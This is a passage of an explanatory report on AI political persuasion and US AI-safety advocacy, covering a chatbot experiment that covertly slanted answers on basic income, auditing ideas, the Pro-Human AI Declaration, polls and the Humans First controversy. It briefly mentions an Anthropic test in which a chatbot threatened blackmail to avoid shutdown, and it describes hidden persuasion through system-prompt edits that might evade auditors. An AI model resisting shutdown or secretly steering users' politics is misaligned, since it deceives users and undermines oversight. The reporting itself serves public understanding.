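The experiment tested one policy, and it is unclear whether the effects would be larger or smaller on other subjects. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where Americans already have strong party loyalties, and in elections that receive a lot of attention. An owner could instead slant a chatbot's answers generally to the left or right, which would create many more opportunities to influence users than slanting answers on a single policy. Velez and colleagues think outsiders could detect such a slant more easily, because it would show up in answers on many subjects.

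A determined company could also do more than these researchers did. They allowed one brief mention per conversation and changed only the system prompt. A company could train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on slanted sources. It would have years instead of eight weeks, and users might come to trust the model as they would a friend. However, the weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the study ended to see whether the effects lasted, but dropped it because the hidden effect was so small.

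The participants were also unrepresentative of the public. The researchers emailed invitations to nearly five million voters, and 4,423 signed up. About half of those in the experiment were registered Democrats, and only 16 percent were Republicans. All had agreed to use a research project's unfamiliar chatbot after reading that they might encounter persuasive information. People who distrust universities and AI companies probably ignored the invitation. The experiment cannot show whether such people would be harder to persuade because they are on their guard, or easier to persuade if they found a chatbot they believed was on their side.

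A small effect can matter if a chatbot has enough users. If it had a billion and shifted one in a hundred, ten million people would change sides. Far fewer could decide an election with a margin of less than a percentage point. But the true effect may be zero, and this calculation assumes that all users talk to the chatbot as often as people who were paid to. It also leaves out rival chatbots, opposing campaigns and everything else people hear before they vote. Still, no television station or newspaper has ever held private conversations with so many people, and the company running the chatbot would need to change only a few lines of text to try to persuade them.

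A campaign on that scale would leave evidence in what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues recommend that independent auditors regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers. In the researchers' own trials, the final instructions led the chatbot to mention basic income in 30 percent of test conversations when it favoured the policy and 23 percent when it opposed it. An auditor who asked a few dozen questions about jobs and money would probably have noticed. A chatbot that treated users differently based on what it remembered about them would be harder to catch. An auditor would need to test it with many invented users, or with real conversations that people agreed to share.

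## The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Regular audits could catch a chatbot that secretly promotes a policy, but requiring or funding them takes political support. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Future of Life Institute tried to build support for AI oversight among Americans who agree on little else. The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose signatories include Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Several of its 33 principles concern manipulation, but none mentions attempts to change adults' political views.

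### The October 2025 statement

Before the declaration, the institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) named Bannon and Glenn Beck before the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The institute's launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also listed the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, a papal adviser on AI, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest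 group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, reported that almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, and the total later passed 71,000.

People could sign such a short text for different reasons. Bannon distrusts technology leaders' motives. The economist Daron Acemoglu also signed, although he criticizes the industry's boldest claims. The signatories did not agree on what they were asking for. Reuters called the proposal a ban, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus or that the public had agreed.

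### The New Orleans meeting

The institute wanted a fuller set of shared principles, so it invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans for 26 to 28 January 2026. Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reports that guests did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the institute, sent out invitations. Joe Allen, formerly of *War Room*, received one, as he had for an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped with the drafting.

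The institute's event page listed staff from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the conservative Heritage Foundation, along with unions, churches, parents' groups and AI safety organisations. Attendees did not have to sign the declaration, and neither the ACLU nor Heritage appeared on an early list of endorsing organisations.

Nobody from the AI industry was invited. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the principles from a similar conference the institute held in 2017 at Asilomar, in California. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's work on the future, told Nguyen that leaving companies out this time was "a very deliberate design choice". At other events, she had watched corporate interests come to dominate because of their size and money. Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, added that some of the institute's former colleagues now ran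 companies racing to build human-level AI, with the backing of the Trump administration.

Excluding the companies probably made the declaration more credible to distrustful audiences, who would have reason to suspect rules that the companies had helped to write. But it also meant that none of the participants would have to follow the rules, or had much reason to point out their drawbacks.

Allen was surprised at how quickly people agreed. Even the least popular position won the approval of 94 percent of those present, or all but about five people in a group of 90. This is less surprising given that the organisers had chosen the guests. According to the institute's press release, Hardin's *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), the coalition also wrote the declaration at several workshops and gathered in New Orleans to ratify it. The text does not mention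 data centers, China, international treaties or open-weight models, all of which would have divided the room. Beck could therefore sign it in March and still tell opponents of data centers in June that they were wrong.

### Who signed, and on what terms

The institute released the declaration on 4 March 2026. Its first supporters included the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the teachers' and actors' unions, Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. The individual signatories included Bannon, Beck, Rice, Allen, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and Geoffrey Miller, who had called for a holy war against AI developers. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now lists more than 900 people and 313 organisations. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against hatred and false information online, joined later.

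The most surprising later signatory is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, because he is trying to build a superintelligence and the declaration repeats the demand to prohibit it. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he promised that Microsoft would stop if the system might "run away from us". *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that he has also called for the leading companies to coordinate on safety and to disclose to third parties how capable their models are. That would be a step towards the declaration's principle of independent oversight, but the principle goes much further by rejecting "industry self-regulation" and calling for outsiders with authority to prohibit a system.

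Suleyman could sign the declaration because it commits signatories to very little. In the institute's published text, they agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The institute alone signed the preamble, where it warns of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, in language that Allen might have written.

Some organisations qualified their support further. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the largest American union federation, published a supplemental statement alongside its endorsement. The federation itself did not sign. Nguyen's article originally said that it had, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, and was later corrected. The Project Liberty Institute, another signatory, wrote that it strongly supported the declaration's vision, but that the provisions on legal liability and competition "will need elaboration". These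 signatures therefore do not show support for any particular bill.

### What the declaration covers

The word "manipulation" appears once in the declaration, in the principle on addiction. Five other principles deal with kinds of influence that people often call manipulation, or with the interests behind it.

| Principle | What it opposes | Whom it protects | Whose conduct it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
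| Child Protection | Interactions that create "emotional attachment or leverage" | Children | Companies |
| No Behavioral Addiction | Compulsive use brought on by manipulation, flattery or attachment | All users | "AIs" |
| No Deceptive Identity | Posing as a human or a professional, or claiming experiences the AI lacks | All users | "AI" |
| Bot-or-Not Labeling | Unlabelled AI content that people could mistake for human work | The public | Nobody named |
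| Psychological Privacy | Exploiting data about users' mental or emotional states | All users | "AI" |
| Trustworthiness | "Perverse private or authoritarian interests" | The public | "AI" |

The principle on children is the clearest because it identifies the victims and the culprits. A company would break it by designing a companion chatbot that told a lonely 12-year-old it would be sad if she logged off. The company could use her emotional attachment to keep her talking or to sell her something. Another principle would require companies to test chatbots before release for harms such as an increase in suicidal thoughts.

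The principles that protect adults mostly restrict "AI" itself, and so treat behavior such as flattery as the chatbot's own choice. Other parts of the declaration would make developers and deployers legally liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, so a court could still hold a company responsible. But the adult protections do not distinguish between a company that slants its chatbot on purpose, a company that trains it carelessly, and a government that pressures the company.

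The principle on psychological privacy comes closest to Allen's warning about messages tailored to each person. It would stop a chatbot from detecting that a user was frightened and choosing its arguments to match, but not from making the same argument to everyone.

The chatbot that secretly promoted or opposed universal basic income for eight weeks shows how much the declaration leaves out. Its users were adults who knew they were talking to an AI, and it did not need to make them dependent on it or exploit their emotional state. Only the last principle in the table would clearly apply, because it requires AI to be "transparent" as well as free of perverse interests. A company that ran such a campaign could argue that wanting to help the unemployed is not a perverse interest. The declaration also contains almost nothing about chatbots that argue openly for a party or policy, although open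 argument is the most effective kind of AI persuasion that researchers have measured.

### Why political persuasion is missing

*Keep the Future Human*, Richardson's account for the G20 Interfaith Forum, describes a session in New Orleans on freedom and privacy. Participants warned that AI-driven manipulation, deepfakes and "context-shaping systems" threaten free will and democracy.

The declaration doesn't name the manipulator, which probably made it easier to agree on. Nguyen notes that opinions of chatbots divide along party lines, with Grok seen as "based" (slang for boldly unfashionable in one's opinions) and Anthropic's models as "woke". Allen thought the distinction was meaningless, but a principle against politically slanted chatbots would have started an argument over which ones were slanted. Conservatives already angry about censorship might also have suspected that such a rule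 would bring more of it. The phrase "perverse private or authoritarian interests" avoids that argument. A *War Room* listener could take it to mean Bannon's broligarchs, an evangelical liberal programmers, and a union member Musk.

Supporters named different culprits when they wrote for their own audiences. In the launch announcement, Aguirre blamed AI companies for concentrating power in "a handful of billionaires and their machines". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". The campaigning group Ekō, which wants a million people to back the declaration, says in its petition *Pro Human Declaration* that billionaires such as Musk and Altman are "infiltrating the highest levels of government". It also blames technology companies for "industrial-scale disinformation",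 which is much closer to a charge of political manipulation than anything in the declaration itself.

Only Toscano's version includes the federal government among the culprits. If the government is part of the project, it is an odd choice to supervise the companies. Ekō's version suggests that the government would supervise them properly if the billionaires did not interfere.

There are more ordinary explanations for the omission. According to Nguyen, participants at the meeting agreed that AI alone should not control lethal autonomous weapons, yet the declaration mentions only weapons of mass destruction. A subject could therefore be left out even if no one objected to it. Child safety was also a more promising cause than political persuasion. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could have pressed that issue alone, but that lawmakers would feel more pressure from unions and religious groups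 acting together. Neither Nguyen nor Richardson reports that anyone proposed a principle on political persuasion and had it rejected. The vague wording may have helped the coalition without anyone planning it.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is more specific elsewhere. It calls for criminal penalties for executives whose companies release prohibited systems aimed at children or cause catastrophic harm, and for review of some highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them. It could also have included a principle that named the owner without taking sides, such as a duty to disclose any instruction that favours a political position. Trump's order on "woke AI" already accepts such disclosure from developers who sell to the government. A similar rule for public chatbots might have appealed to both political sides, and an auditor could check it far more easily than a ban on perverse interests.

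### The institute's poll

Javorsky told Nguyen that activists in a room together can easily believe they represent the public, so the institute tested the principles on voters. It worked with the firm Tavern Research to survey 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026. In the main question, described in its *New Poll* (2026), the institute asked them to choose between two visions of AI.

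In the first, AI serves people instead of replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents the concentration of power, and companies answer for the harm they cause. Children, relationships and privacy are strongly protected. In the second, AI advances quickly without heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. The first won by 80 percent to 10. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 89 percent chose it. Among Trump voters, 73 percent chose it and 14 percent chose the second.

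This is good evidence that voters like the first description, but weaker evidence that they support the declaration's policies. The first option combines at least six goals, so a parent who cares only about protecting children would choose it even if she opposed breaking up large companies. It also mentions no drawbacks. People who favour fast development usually argue that it will bring new medicines, economic growth or an advantage over China, but the second option mentions none of these benefits. Voters might answer differently if asked to choose between requiring government approval for powerful models, even if it delayed new drugs by several years, and faster progress with a greater risk of accidents.

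The survey also asked people whether they agreed with individual principles, and 69 to 85 percent did. As with the conspiracy scales, a tendency to agree with any statement may have raised these figures, and several of the principles were hard to reject. For example, 83 percent agreed that AI companies should be honest about what their products can do, which few voters would oppose. The result on superintelligence is more informative because following that principle would mean giving something up. Even so, 69 percent supported prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and only 9 percent opposed the prohibition.

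The institute had an interest in the outcome, as it was spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign for AI rules. It had also overstated an earlier poll result. The poll, which it released with the October 2025 statement, found that 5 percent of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development and 73 percent supported robust regulation. Tegmark said in the announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He appears to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo, which would include people with no opinion. According to Richardson, Aguirre told the participants in New Orleans that 95 percent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulated.

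### Independent polls

Polls by organisations that do not campaign for AI rules also found more support for regulation than opposition, but the size of the majority depended heavily on the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens that began two days before the institute's survey and asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Balara's (2026) *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* describes a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May. The Center Square, a news site, commissioned a poll of 2,585 people in June.

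| Poll | Choice offered | Overall result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Two visions of AI | 80% to 10% for more control | 89% (Harris voters) | 73% (Trump voters) |
| Fox News | Protect the public or promote innovation | 80% to 19% for protection | 83% | 77% |
| Annenberg | Too little, about right or too much regulation | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much | 77% | 53% |
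| The Center Square | Too little, about right or too much regulation | 45% too little, 23% about right, 13% too much | – | – |

Fox News got the same 80 percent as the institute, so an advocate's wording cannot be the only reason for such a high figure. Both polls made people choose between two options, one of which sounded much safer. Annenberg let people say that the current amount of regulation was about right, and a quarter did. Republican support in that poll was 53 percent, a narrow majority. The Center Square's lower figure shows how much results can vary even when the questions are similar. About a fifth of its respondents chose none of the three answers.

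People also agree less about who should act. In the Fox News poll, 54 percent said the technology industry has a great deal of responsibility for dealing with AI, and 51 percent said the same of the federal government. The declaration, by contrast, rejects self-regulation. About six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

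### Party and distrust

The institute presents the support of Trump voters as proof that its principles reach across American politics. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows why those voters can't stand in for the distrustful audiences that listen to Bannon.

| Share with little or no confidence in… | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
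|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

In 2024, under a Democratic president, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt that the government could regulate AI. By February 2026, with Trump in office, this had reversed. Democrats had also become more distrustful of AI companies, and Republicans less. Much of this change probably reflects who was president rather than a lasting disposition to trust or distrust institutions.

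A Trump voter in the institute's poll may therefore trust both the government and the companies, and a Harris voter may trust neither. The institute's write-up breaks down the results only by vote, so it cannot show whether distrustful people support the declaration.

Some people who distrust the government still want it to regulate AI. In Pew's survey, 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in Annenberg's, 65 percent thought it had done too little. If both figures are right, at least three in ten Americans hold both views. The declaration offers them "independent oversight" but does not say who would appoint the overseers or how the public could remove them.

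## Safety advocates' appeals to conservatives and the charge of a front

People who want the government to regulate AI may still refuse to follow those campaigning for regulation. In September 2025 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller tried to win conservatives over with a speech at the National Conservatism Conference. In 2026 the advocacy group Humans First tried town halls and protests. Conservative writers accused the group of being a covert operation by the AI safety movement, and because part of the accusation was true, the rest was easier to believe.

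### Geoffrey Miller's speech

Miller describes himself as a conservative and an effective altruist. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and some of its wealthiest donors have funded AI safety work. Miller thought safety advocates, most of whom lean left, were neglecting possible allies while Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress.

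He told the conference that superintelligence was "a false god" that would ruin five things national conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. On survival, he made the standard safety case that nobody understands how AI systems work or knows how to keep them in line with human interests. Developers don't write a system line by line like ordinary software, he said, and reading its trillion or so internal numbers aloud would take about 130,000 years. But Miller said many people found extinction too speculative or too distant, so he spent most of the speech on what would happen if humanity survived and the industry got what it wanted.

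Miller's main warning about manipulation concerned education. He predicted that companies would train superintelligent tutors to have "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values", giving the industry "total educational and ideological control over future generations". This is a fear of owner steering, and like Jeff Kinley and Alex McFarland, Miller based it on the developers' politics. No persuasion experiment has found an effect close to total control, but the experiments tested adults for eight weeks at most, not children taught by chatbots for years.

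Miller compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs, multiply without limit and never assimilate. He predicted that families would end up on welfare, and that AI girlfriends and boyfriends would be so attentive that young people would lose interest in marrying each other. He said he had no objection to narrow tools like the AI used by a matchmaking company he advises. He also said the developers were mostly atheists who had created a "trendy millenarian cult" around superintelligence.

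In his speech, Miller kept the strictest safety advocates' conclusion that every country should stop developing superintelligence. He also answered the argument about China as they do, by saying that nobody wins a race to build something nobody can control, so both rivals have reason to stop. But he never explained why a superintelligence would kill people, leaving out the usual argument that it might do so as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. He also said nothing about how inspectors would find a secret project, or about smaller steps such as testing models before release.

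Miller added an accusation of malice to the safety argument, saying that the industry "aims to ruin everything national conservatives know and love". The argument doesn't depend on such an aim, since a company that sincerely wants to cure diseases could still lose control of what it builds. He also wanted people to treat the developers as "apostates to our faith", although he has elsewhere called himself an agnostic.

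Miller also overstated how far experts agree. He said that "almost everyone in AI" understood that building superintelligence would be Russian roulette with the whole species. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report from April 2026, most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. An expert can reject an imminent danger and still fear a later one, but this is not the near-unanimity Miller described. He also claimed that the more people know about AI, the more likely they think extinction is. When a reader of the published text challenged this, he conceded that he should have said the more they know about AI risks and AI safety. That claim is weaker because people who are already worried are the most likely to study the risks.

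### Humans First

Joe Allen, who interviewed Miller for *War Room*, was by then planning his own movement, Humans First. The fullest account is Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. In 2025 Allen met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that researches AI risks and has a separate lobbying arm. Allen says they began discussing Humans First that summer. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the organisation in California.

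Allen did not share the safety researchers' expectation of catastrophe. Transformer reports that he found their warnings compelling enough to build a social movement on, even if exaggerated. He also said the task was to alert people to "false narratives, exaggerated narratives, manipulative narratives". A distrustful listener could fairly ask why a movement meant to alert people to exaggerated narratives should be built on exaggerated warnings.

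Humans First launched publicly in March 2026 as a nonpartisan group with a left and a right "coalition". Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the left. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organiser and co-founder of Women for Trump, led the right. Jeremy Ornstein, another organiser, came from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. A Spitfire News reporter who attended a town hall in a Manhattan church that month thought the audience leaned liberal. All three speakers had backgrounds in left-wing organising, while Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak. The organisers asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their large investors.

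Nearly everyone at the meeting raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them. But Humans First supported a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission for children to open accounts with companion chatbots. Spitfire News pointed out that enforcing such a law would probably require adults to upload identity documents, creating databases that governments or hackers could exploit. Allen dismissed the objection, though his own warnings about digital money concern the same kind of control.

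The alliance lasted about a month in public. In April Humans First became a conservative organisation with Kremer as its chair, and began turning the left coalition into a separate group. Kremer said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that left and right could not work as one organisation because "our lexicon is different". In Transformer's view, accusations from conservatives with access to Trump also played a significant part in the split. Allen, who still wanted a nonpartisan movement even if it was a "pipe dream", left because of the split. He kept arguing the case on his own, and in September he debated Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, at an event on the new American right described in Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*.

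Kremer, who already had a following, told the Washington Examiner that stories of chatbots manipulating children or helping adults take their own lives had drawn her to the issue. She helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. She denied that Trump had lost the 2020 election and was among the first to promote the false theory that Barack Obama was born abroad. Chris Barron, the group's spokesman, objected to the phrase "conspiracy theories" and said she had only asked questions about voting irregularities and the origins of COVID.

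### The Dossier's accusation

In March 2026 the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel published *Astroturf and EA Dollars* in The Dossier. "Astroturf" means a campaign that professionals set up to look like a spontaneous movement of ordinary people, and "EA" is effective altruism. Schachtel called Humans First a "censorship vehicle" that the effective altruist left had disguised for conservative use. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, shared a version of the article on X during the Manhattan town hall. His post received more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, and Elon Musk called the article "troubling".

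Several of the factual claims hold up. Fox News Digital reviewed the incorporation records and found Center for AI Safety staff listed as the first employees, as quoted by Curtis (2026), in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. Ornstein told NBC News that the centre had incubated the group and given it a start-up loan. The centre had in turn received millions from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which is rooted in effective altruism and backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. (The same foundation is the main funder of Transformer, as that site discloses.)

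| Schachtel's claim | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety staff founded Humans First | True |
| Moskovitz's foundation gave the centre more than $12 million | Roughly right: Transformer puts it at over $10.5 million by early 2024 |
| The founders hid where the group came from | Partly true: organisers confirmed it when reporters asked, but the size of the loan is secret |
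| The centre's allies recruited conservatives to make the cause acceptable | True that they sought conservatives; Allen denies that anyone used him |
| Bannon and Beck signed the "founding document" | Misleading: they signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which another organisation produced |
| The purpose is censorship | Unsupported |

The loan matters most because, until Humans First repays it, the centre's money is helping to support a movement that says it answers to everyday Americans. The group had not repaid it by August. Kremer would not say how large the loan was, and the group did not answer a question about whether it had other funders. In May, Kremer said that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and that Moskovitz had not donated to the centre for several years. There is no evidence of a direct grant, but the donations that Transformer counted began only in November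 2022, so "several years" is generous. The centre wrote that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better, but that does not explain the millions it had accepted.

Schachtel is less convincing about Allen. He linked the group to the Future of Life Institute, but the institute's invitations to Manhattan and New Orleans do not show that it recruited Allen for Humans First. Allen had summed up his beliefs with the words "Humans First" in May 2025, before the talks that he says led to the group. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," he told NBC News. The accusation fits Kremer better. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who leads another AI safety group, said people at the centre had asked him who could head the conservative half, and he recommended her.

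Schachtel's most serious charge was that the group wants to censor what AI systems may say about politics, but Schachtel offered no document, bill or example to support it. The group has campaigned about company money in politics, children's accounts and data centers. The Washington Examiner reported that in May the group also published a letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful new models before their release. Officials could misuse such a power to control what chatbots say, but that possibility is not evidence that the group wants censorship. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the centre's lobbying arm, lists its aims as American leadership in AI and protection from national security threats, though an organisation's description of itself proves little. Identity checks could discourage people from speaking or reading freely, but that objection applies to a particular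 child-safety law and does not concern what AI systems may say about politics.

Whether Humans First is astroturf depends on how the word is defined. Professionals founded it with outside money and spoke for people who had not yet joined, but real people did come later. At a protest in New Jersey in July, Transformer found more than 30 people standing in wildfire smoke and heavy rain to oppose a local data center. Humans First had not sought them out, and most knew little about it beyond its name. A Republican consultant was apparently wrong to claim that photographs of the group's protesters were AI-generated.

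Later versions of the accusation were weaker. In June, Berrien noted in *Fake MAGA?*, a Daily Wire article, that the group used Action Network, an organising platform meant for progressives. But he treated the group's nonpartisan label as a retreat from its "America First" branding, although the nonpartisan label came first. In July, Curtis called the group's conservative label "a lie" because Green Party members had organised some of the protests. But local groups could sign up to host those protests, so their involvement does not show who controlled the organisation.

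### A suspicion that fits both sides

The charge worked because it fitted what the audience already believed. Kremer tells conservatives that technology billionaires have "bought off everybody they possibly can" in Washington, and Schachtel told them that a technology billionaire had bought the people making that claim. Both stories involve a hidden manipulator who made a fortune from Facebook or a similar company, and both warn of censorship. When Kremer announced the new conservative organisation, she blamed the same billionaires who had "silenced anyone who questioned the COVID narrative". A listener who accepted that had little reason to dismiss the idea that one of them was behind Humans First.

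Schachtel also made agreement look suspicious. He accepted that Bannon's and Beck's fears might be genuine, but wrote that the coalition's designers had "harvested" them. By this reasoning, a sincere conservative's support for AI regulation is evidence that the operation succeeded, and it is hard to imagine what would count as evidence against the claim. Allen's 2023 remark about control that "looks like opposition" had followed the same reasoning. Allen now turned the suspicion back on Schachtel, saying that the article itself raised questions about "shadowy influence operations".

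Two comments under the article suggest how readers respond to the argument. One reader, from "the firearms world", had learned to hear "safety" as a disguise for gun control. Another was disappointed in Beck for "falling for this trap". Neither needed to know anything about AI to reach a conclusion, though two comments cannot show how many people changed their minds.

The accusers have interests too. Musk owns an AI company, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. By August, Schachtel was a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action. The Innovation Council promotes Trump's plan for American dominance in AI. A conservative who judges a claim by who pays for it would therefore have to distrust both camps. But the accusers' interests don't make the incorporation records false, just as Moskovitz's donations don't make the warnings about AI false.

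Conservatives also had their own reasons to want regulation. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that she first thought of a child-protection law Texas had just passed, which the ban would undo. She objected months before Humans First existed.

### Criticism from the left

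Some left-wing critics think the safety movement is a front for the AI companies. Spitfire News cited the suspicion that groups such as the Center for AI Safety are a "smokescreen", whose talk of extinction helps the largest companies get the policies they want. The centre has disputed this. Humans First asks politicians to pledge to refuse money from Anthropic and OpenAI, which a front group would be unlikely to do, though critics could still argue that the companies gain more from the fear than they lose from the pledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, denied in The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates raise the alarm to help the companies, but saw a "real risk" of many in the movement being "too cozy" with them.

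A different criticism is that belief in superintelligence is a kind of religion. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, calls it a cult whose billionaire members expect to create all-knowing beings, upload their minds and leave most people superfluous. Maréchal mainly targets men such as Musk who want to build the technology, but also adopts a list of related beliefs by the scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, which includes effective altruism. A year earlier, Miller had told conservatives that AI developers belonged to a cult, but he is an effective altruist, so Maréchal's classification places him in one of the suspect movements too.

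The comparison fairly describes some people's hopes, but it does not settle whether superintelligence is possible, because a group can hold a belief with religious fervour and still be right. Maréchal also defines superintelligence as sentient and omnipotent, which makes it easier to ridicule. A safety researcher can expect machines to surpass people at intellectual work without thinking they will be conscious, or wanting to merge with them.

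### Paying influencers

Safety groups have also paid people who already have a public following. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required that 60 percent of their output in that time deal with AI's effects on society.

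These arrangements don't require creators to agree with their sponsors. Hank Green of SciShow said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Some of the videos cover milder subjects, such as how fast AI is improving. But viewers who trust a creator's choice of topics may not realise that a campaign helped choose the topic of a sponsored video. Sceptics of the safety movement will treat any undisclosed payment as proof of an influence operation.

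Competition for attention also affects accuracy. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about the Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. People who saw only the new title would not learn that the events took place in an invented test. Calvary Hanford's prophecy update had misled its audience about the same experiment in much the same way.

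### Arguments for and against the outreach

Safety advocates have strong reasons to appeal to conservatives. In a 2025 Pew survey quoted by Transformer, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, so advocates who spoke only to the left would ignore about half of the worried public. Explaining a danger in terms of what listeners value is ordinary persuasion, and a parent who cares about her children's faith has good reason to care who programs their AI tutor. Distrustful people are also unlikely to listen to a laboratory or a university, so somebody they trust has to make the argument.

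Most objections concern what the audience is not told. Sapiens First, a smaller group seeking $750,000 for a similar populist campaign, has informal advisers from AI safety organisations whose names it keeps private, though it invites prospective donors to ask. Its appeal to other advocates, *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, describes populism as happening anyway and as something reformers might "use". That wording helps Schachtel's case. A group that would be embarrassed for its supporters to read what it tells its funders should change one of the two messages.

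Concealment can mislead both progressives and conservatives. Renee Spaziani, who helped to organise the New Jersey protest, learned about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally from a journalist on the day of the protest. Some progressives had already written to her, worried that the group stood for causes they opposed. A conservative at the same protest might have been just as surprised to learn about the Center for AI Safety. If every event page had said who founded the group, who lent it money and who leads it, the group would have lost some recruits, but Schachtel would have had much less to reveal.

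Religious appeals raise a further problem when the speaker does not share the religion. When one safety advocate suggested warning evangelicals that AI could be the Antichrist, a Catholic who had grown up evangelical replied that it was dishonest to steer other people's beliefs in a convenient direction without sharing them. The Catholic also thought the warning would fail, because many Christians have heard such claims before and seen them lead to cults. Miller's talk of demons and false gods is open to the same charge of dishonesty, although he plainly believes that superintelligence would be a catastrophe.

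Working with conspiracy theorists may also strengthen beliefs that have nothing to do with AI. Humans First gave Kremer a new platform and hired Cathy Latham as its Texas director. Latham had signed a document falsely certifying that Trump won Georgia in 2020. The Turkish survey found that people who believe conspiracy theories about AI tend to believe other ones too, so a campaign that talks about secret plots probably attracts people who suspect others. That correlation cannot show whether the campaign makes those suspicions worse. The risk is easier to justify if the group corrects its own speakers, but when asked about Kremer's record, Barron defended it.

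The alliance may not even produce the policies that safety advocates want. *Announcing Humans in Control*, from another grassroots group, lists the danger that volunteers will campaign for measures that don't address the risks the group cares about. It also says that people may care about present harms without wanting to organise against a loss of control. Talcott (2026) reported in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* that Humans First was running an "AI Data Center Revolt" bus tour by September 2026. Residents who stop a data center may protect their water and quiet, but the company can build it in another county and train the same model there.

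## The 2026 letter to Trump, the Washington assembly and the midterm elections

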